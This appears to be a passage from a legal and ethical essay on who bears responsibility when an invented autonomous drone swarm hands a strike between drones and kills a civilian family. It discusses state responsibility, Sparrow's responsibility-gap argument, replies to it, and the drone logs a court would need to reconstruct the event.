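A state can be responsible under international law even if no soldier or official is guilty of a crime. Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Attribution is simple here because the major and the sergeant belong to the armed forces and used the drones on duty, so the drones do not need any legal status of their own.

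The second condition is harder to meet than supporters of state responsibility sometimes suggest, because the law requires only feasible precautions and civilian deaths alone do not prove a breach. But a court can look at the armed forces as a whole. They knew that batteries fail, chose software that could delay a strike without alerting anyone, and had no rule requiring a second look at the target. Each of these failings may be too minor to convict the person behind it, but together they probably amount to a failure to take feasible precautions.

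Suppose also that the second bomber's camera recorded the family for fifteen seconds before the strike. A pilot who saw them would have had to hold fire. The state could argue that the danger never became apparent to a person, but accepting this would reward armed forces for removing people who might notice civilians. A better reading is that a state that replaces a pilot with a camera must arrange for a person to watch the video or for the software to stop the attack.

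The relatives may still struggle to get compensation. The victims' own government usually has to bring a claim between states, and a government that has killed its citizens will not bring one against itself. In occupied parts of Ukraine, a mistaken Ukrainian strike would probably kill Ukrainians, whose families would have to go to a national court or a human-rights court. States also sometimes pay without admitting responsibility, as the United States did after the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner.

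### Sparrow's argument

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004, in an article about machines that learn. Robert Sparrow applied the worry to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007), and his argument runs as follows:

1. A war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it.
2. The designers of a truly autonomous weapon are not responsible for its unexpected choices if they disclosed its limits, because its autonomy means that they cannot control or fully predict what it does.
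3. The commander is not fairly responsible either, since the commander's orders do not determine which target the machine attacks.
4. The machine cannot be responsible, because it cannot suffer and so cannot be punished.
5. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who act independently enough that an officer does not fully control them but are not mature enough to bear full responsibility.

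His argument concerns machines much more independent than the two bombers. Their handover followed a fixed rule, which the developer could predict and the major could have asked about. Many ordinary accidents of war also leave nobody guilty. If the family had walked into the trench while an artillery shell was in the air, few people would say the shell had created a responsibility gap.

But at 18:11 there was a new choice between sending the second bomber despite the delay, looking at the trench again, and cancelling. If a human dispatcher had made that choice, an investigator could have asked whether the dispatcher had considered the delay, and could have blamed them for being careless. The two drones made the choice based on distance, battery and munitions. Sparrow's argument has some force here even though the software was predictable, because no one considered a choice that a person would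 normally have to justify.

### Three replies

A common reply is that commanders answer for choosing a weapon and setting its limits. The military lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher argued in *"Out of the Loop"* (2013) that a person remains responsible for the decision to use an autonomous weapon even without controlling each engagement. For an agreement between machines, this reply works well if the commander knew that such agreements could happen and could restrict them. The major did not need to foresee this exact handover at 18:11, because batteries fail often enough that a prudent commander would ask what happens when one does.

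It works badly if the major never learned about the handover rule or had no setting to change it. In the Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026), Burak Oktenli argues that engineers and commanders settle how a swarm combines its members' decisions long before it flies. A commander, he writes, "cannot retroactively locate a human decision that the architecture never required". In one arrangement he describes, each drone attacks only when it meets its own targeting threshold, and human confirmations are recorded, so responsibility is fairly easy to trace. In another, success is attributed to the group as a whole, and responsibility is spread across all of it. In a third, one drone leads, so an investigator knows where to look, but every follower repeats the leader's mistakes.

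Kupriienko's leaderless swarm seems closest to the group arrangement, though the scout that maps the bombers' route could also pass its errors on to them, as a leader would. Oktenli wants the legal review of a new weapon to establish where a human makes a judgement in each mode of operation. In the invented case, that review might have shown that the mode for replacing a failed drone involved no human judgement.

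Marcus Schulzke proposed sharing responsibility in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013) because many people in a chain of command shape what a weapon does. This fits the invented case better than blaming one person, since the developer left out a warning, the major approved too long a window, and the sergeant sent the scout away. A court dividing compensation could assign each of them a percentage, and an army could correct all three mistakes.

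Criminal law cannot add up several people's faults in the same way. If three people were each slightly careless, none of them may be responsible enough to convict. Oktenli cites a 2022 study by Vincent Boulanin, of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, which lists the number of people involved as one reason autonomous weapons make accountability difficult. The reply is stronger when an army assigns the duties beforehand. If the sergeant's written duties had included keeping a camera on the trench until the strike, sending the scout away would have been a clear failure by the sergeant.

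The law professor Rebecca Crootof argues in *War Torts* (2016) that states should be liable for serious violations of the law of war by autonomous weapons, whether or not an individual is to blame. A broader version would make a state pay for every civilian its autonomous weapons wrongly kill, even if the state took all feasible precautions. The family would then have to prove only whose weapon it was and what harm it did, so the agreement between the drones would not affect their claim. A state that expected to pay would also have a reason to buy software that requires human approval before sending a late bomber.

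The broader rule would need new law. It would answer only part of Sparrow's complaint, because paying compensation is different from holding someone morally responsible for a death. A rich state might treat the payments as a running cost. The rule would still leave the family's relatives better off than they are now, when they may get neither a conviction nor money.

### If someone had hidden the first bomber

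Suppose instead that the battery is sound at 18:11, but a network officer suspects malware and makes the first bomber undiscoverable to the other drones. The second bomber takes over, and the family still dies at 18:21. The power to hide a drone in this way comes from NATO's design for cyber-defence agents and is not a known feature of Swarmer's software.

The duty to take precautions covers the choice of means as well as the target, so it should apply to the network officer even though that officer did not choose the trench or order an attack. An officer who grounds one aircraft so that another with larger bombs will carry out the raid has helped decide how the attack happens. The same should hold when the order changes network settings instead of grounding an aircraft.

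Whether hiding the bomber was a targeting decision should depend on what the officer knew. If the officer's screen warned that hiding the bomber would pass its strike to another drone and delay it by nine minutes, then confirming the order was a targeting decision, and the officer should have checked the trench or told the sergeant. If the officer had no way to know that a strike was under way, hiding the bomber affected the attack in the same way as the battery fault, and calling it a targeting decision would blame the officer for a consequence nobody had shown them. The fault would lie with whoever built or approved a control that could change an attack without warning the officer using it.

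The officer who could have checked the list of active strikes and didn't falls in between. That looks like negligence, but whether it breaches the duty depends on how much time the malware left for checking. Showing officers the affected tasks before they hide a drone would remove most of the doubt. It would also make it harder for an officer to quietly choose the attacker by hiding drones while claiming only to manage the network.

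### The records a court would need

A court would have to reconstruct about twenty minutes of events, some of which took place only in messages between drones.

| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| What did the major and the sergeant authorise? | Their orders, with the target, area, weapon and time limit |
| What did they know? | The surveillance video and a copy of what their screens displayed |
| Why did the strike change hands? | Battery data, the drones' messages, and the software version and settings |
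| Had anyone hidden a drone? | The order, with the name of the person who gave it and the reason |
| What did the second bomber's camera record? | Its video and the software's assessment of that video |
| Could anyone have stopped the strike? | The time of every radio contact with the sergeant |

Oktenli also wants the record to show whether the drones' sensors agreed, what probability the system assigned to its conclusion, and whether that conclusion changed back and forth. He points out that even an unaltered record cannot prove that the sensors were right. If an enemy had fed the bomber a false position, its log might place it over the trench when it was over a farmhouse 200 metres away. Investigators would need wreckage, witnesses or satellite images to find out.

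Public accounts of Swarmer's software do not show which of these records its drones keep in combat. Kupriienko says one aim of testing is to trace every error to its cause, and Fink and Westlake count accountability after a mission as part of a working autonomous system. Both statements are encouraging, but errors are much easier to trace on a test range than after an attack under jamming.

Recovering the drones' logs is harder than storing them. If three drones each recorded ten 200-byte entries every second for half an hour, the logs would total under 11 megabytes, without video. A quadcopter that drops its bombs can fly home with its log, but an FPV usually destroys its log in the attack, so Swarmer's move towards smaller drones may leave investigators with less evidence. The other drones might preserve some of the lost information, since each is supposed to know what the rest are doing.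 In the invented case, the scout could have carried home a copy of the handover record. But if developers cut the messages between drones to prevent another overload, they might also remove details that a court would want.

The armed forces and the developer would control most of these records, and both would have reasons to keep them private, including the risk of showing the enemy how the drones work. A missing log would probably help the accused in a criminal trial, where the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, but it could hurt the state in a claim for compensation. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, about mines that damaged British warships in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice accepted that a victim may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence when another state controls the place where the evidence would be found. A court could extend that reasoning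 to a state that controls the drones' logs and does not produce them.
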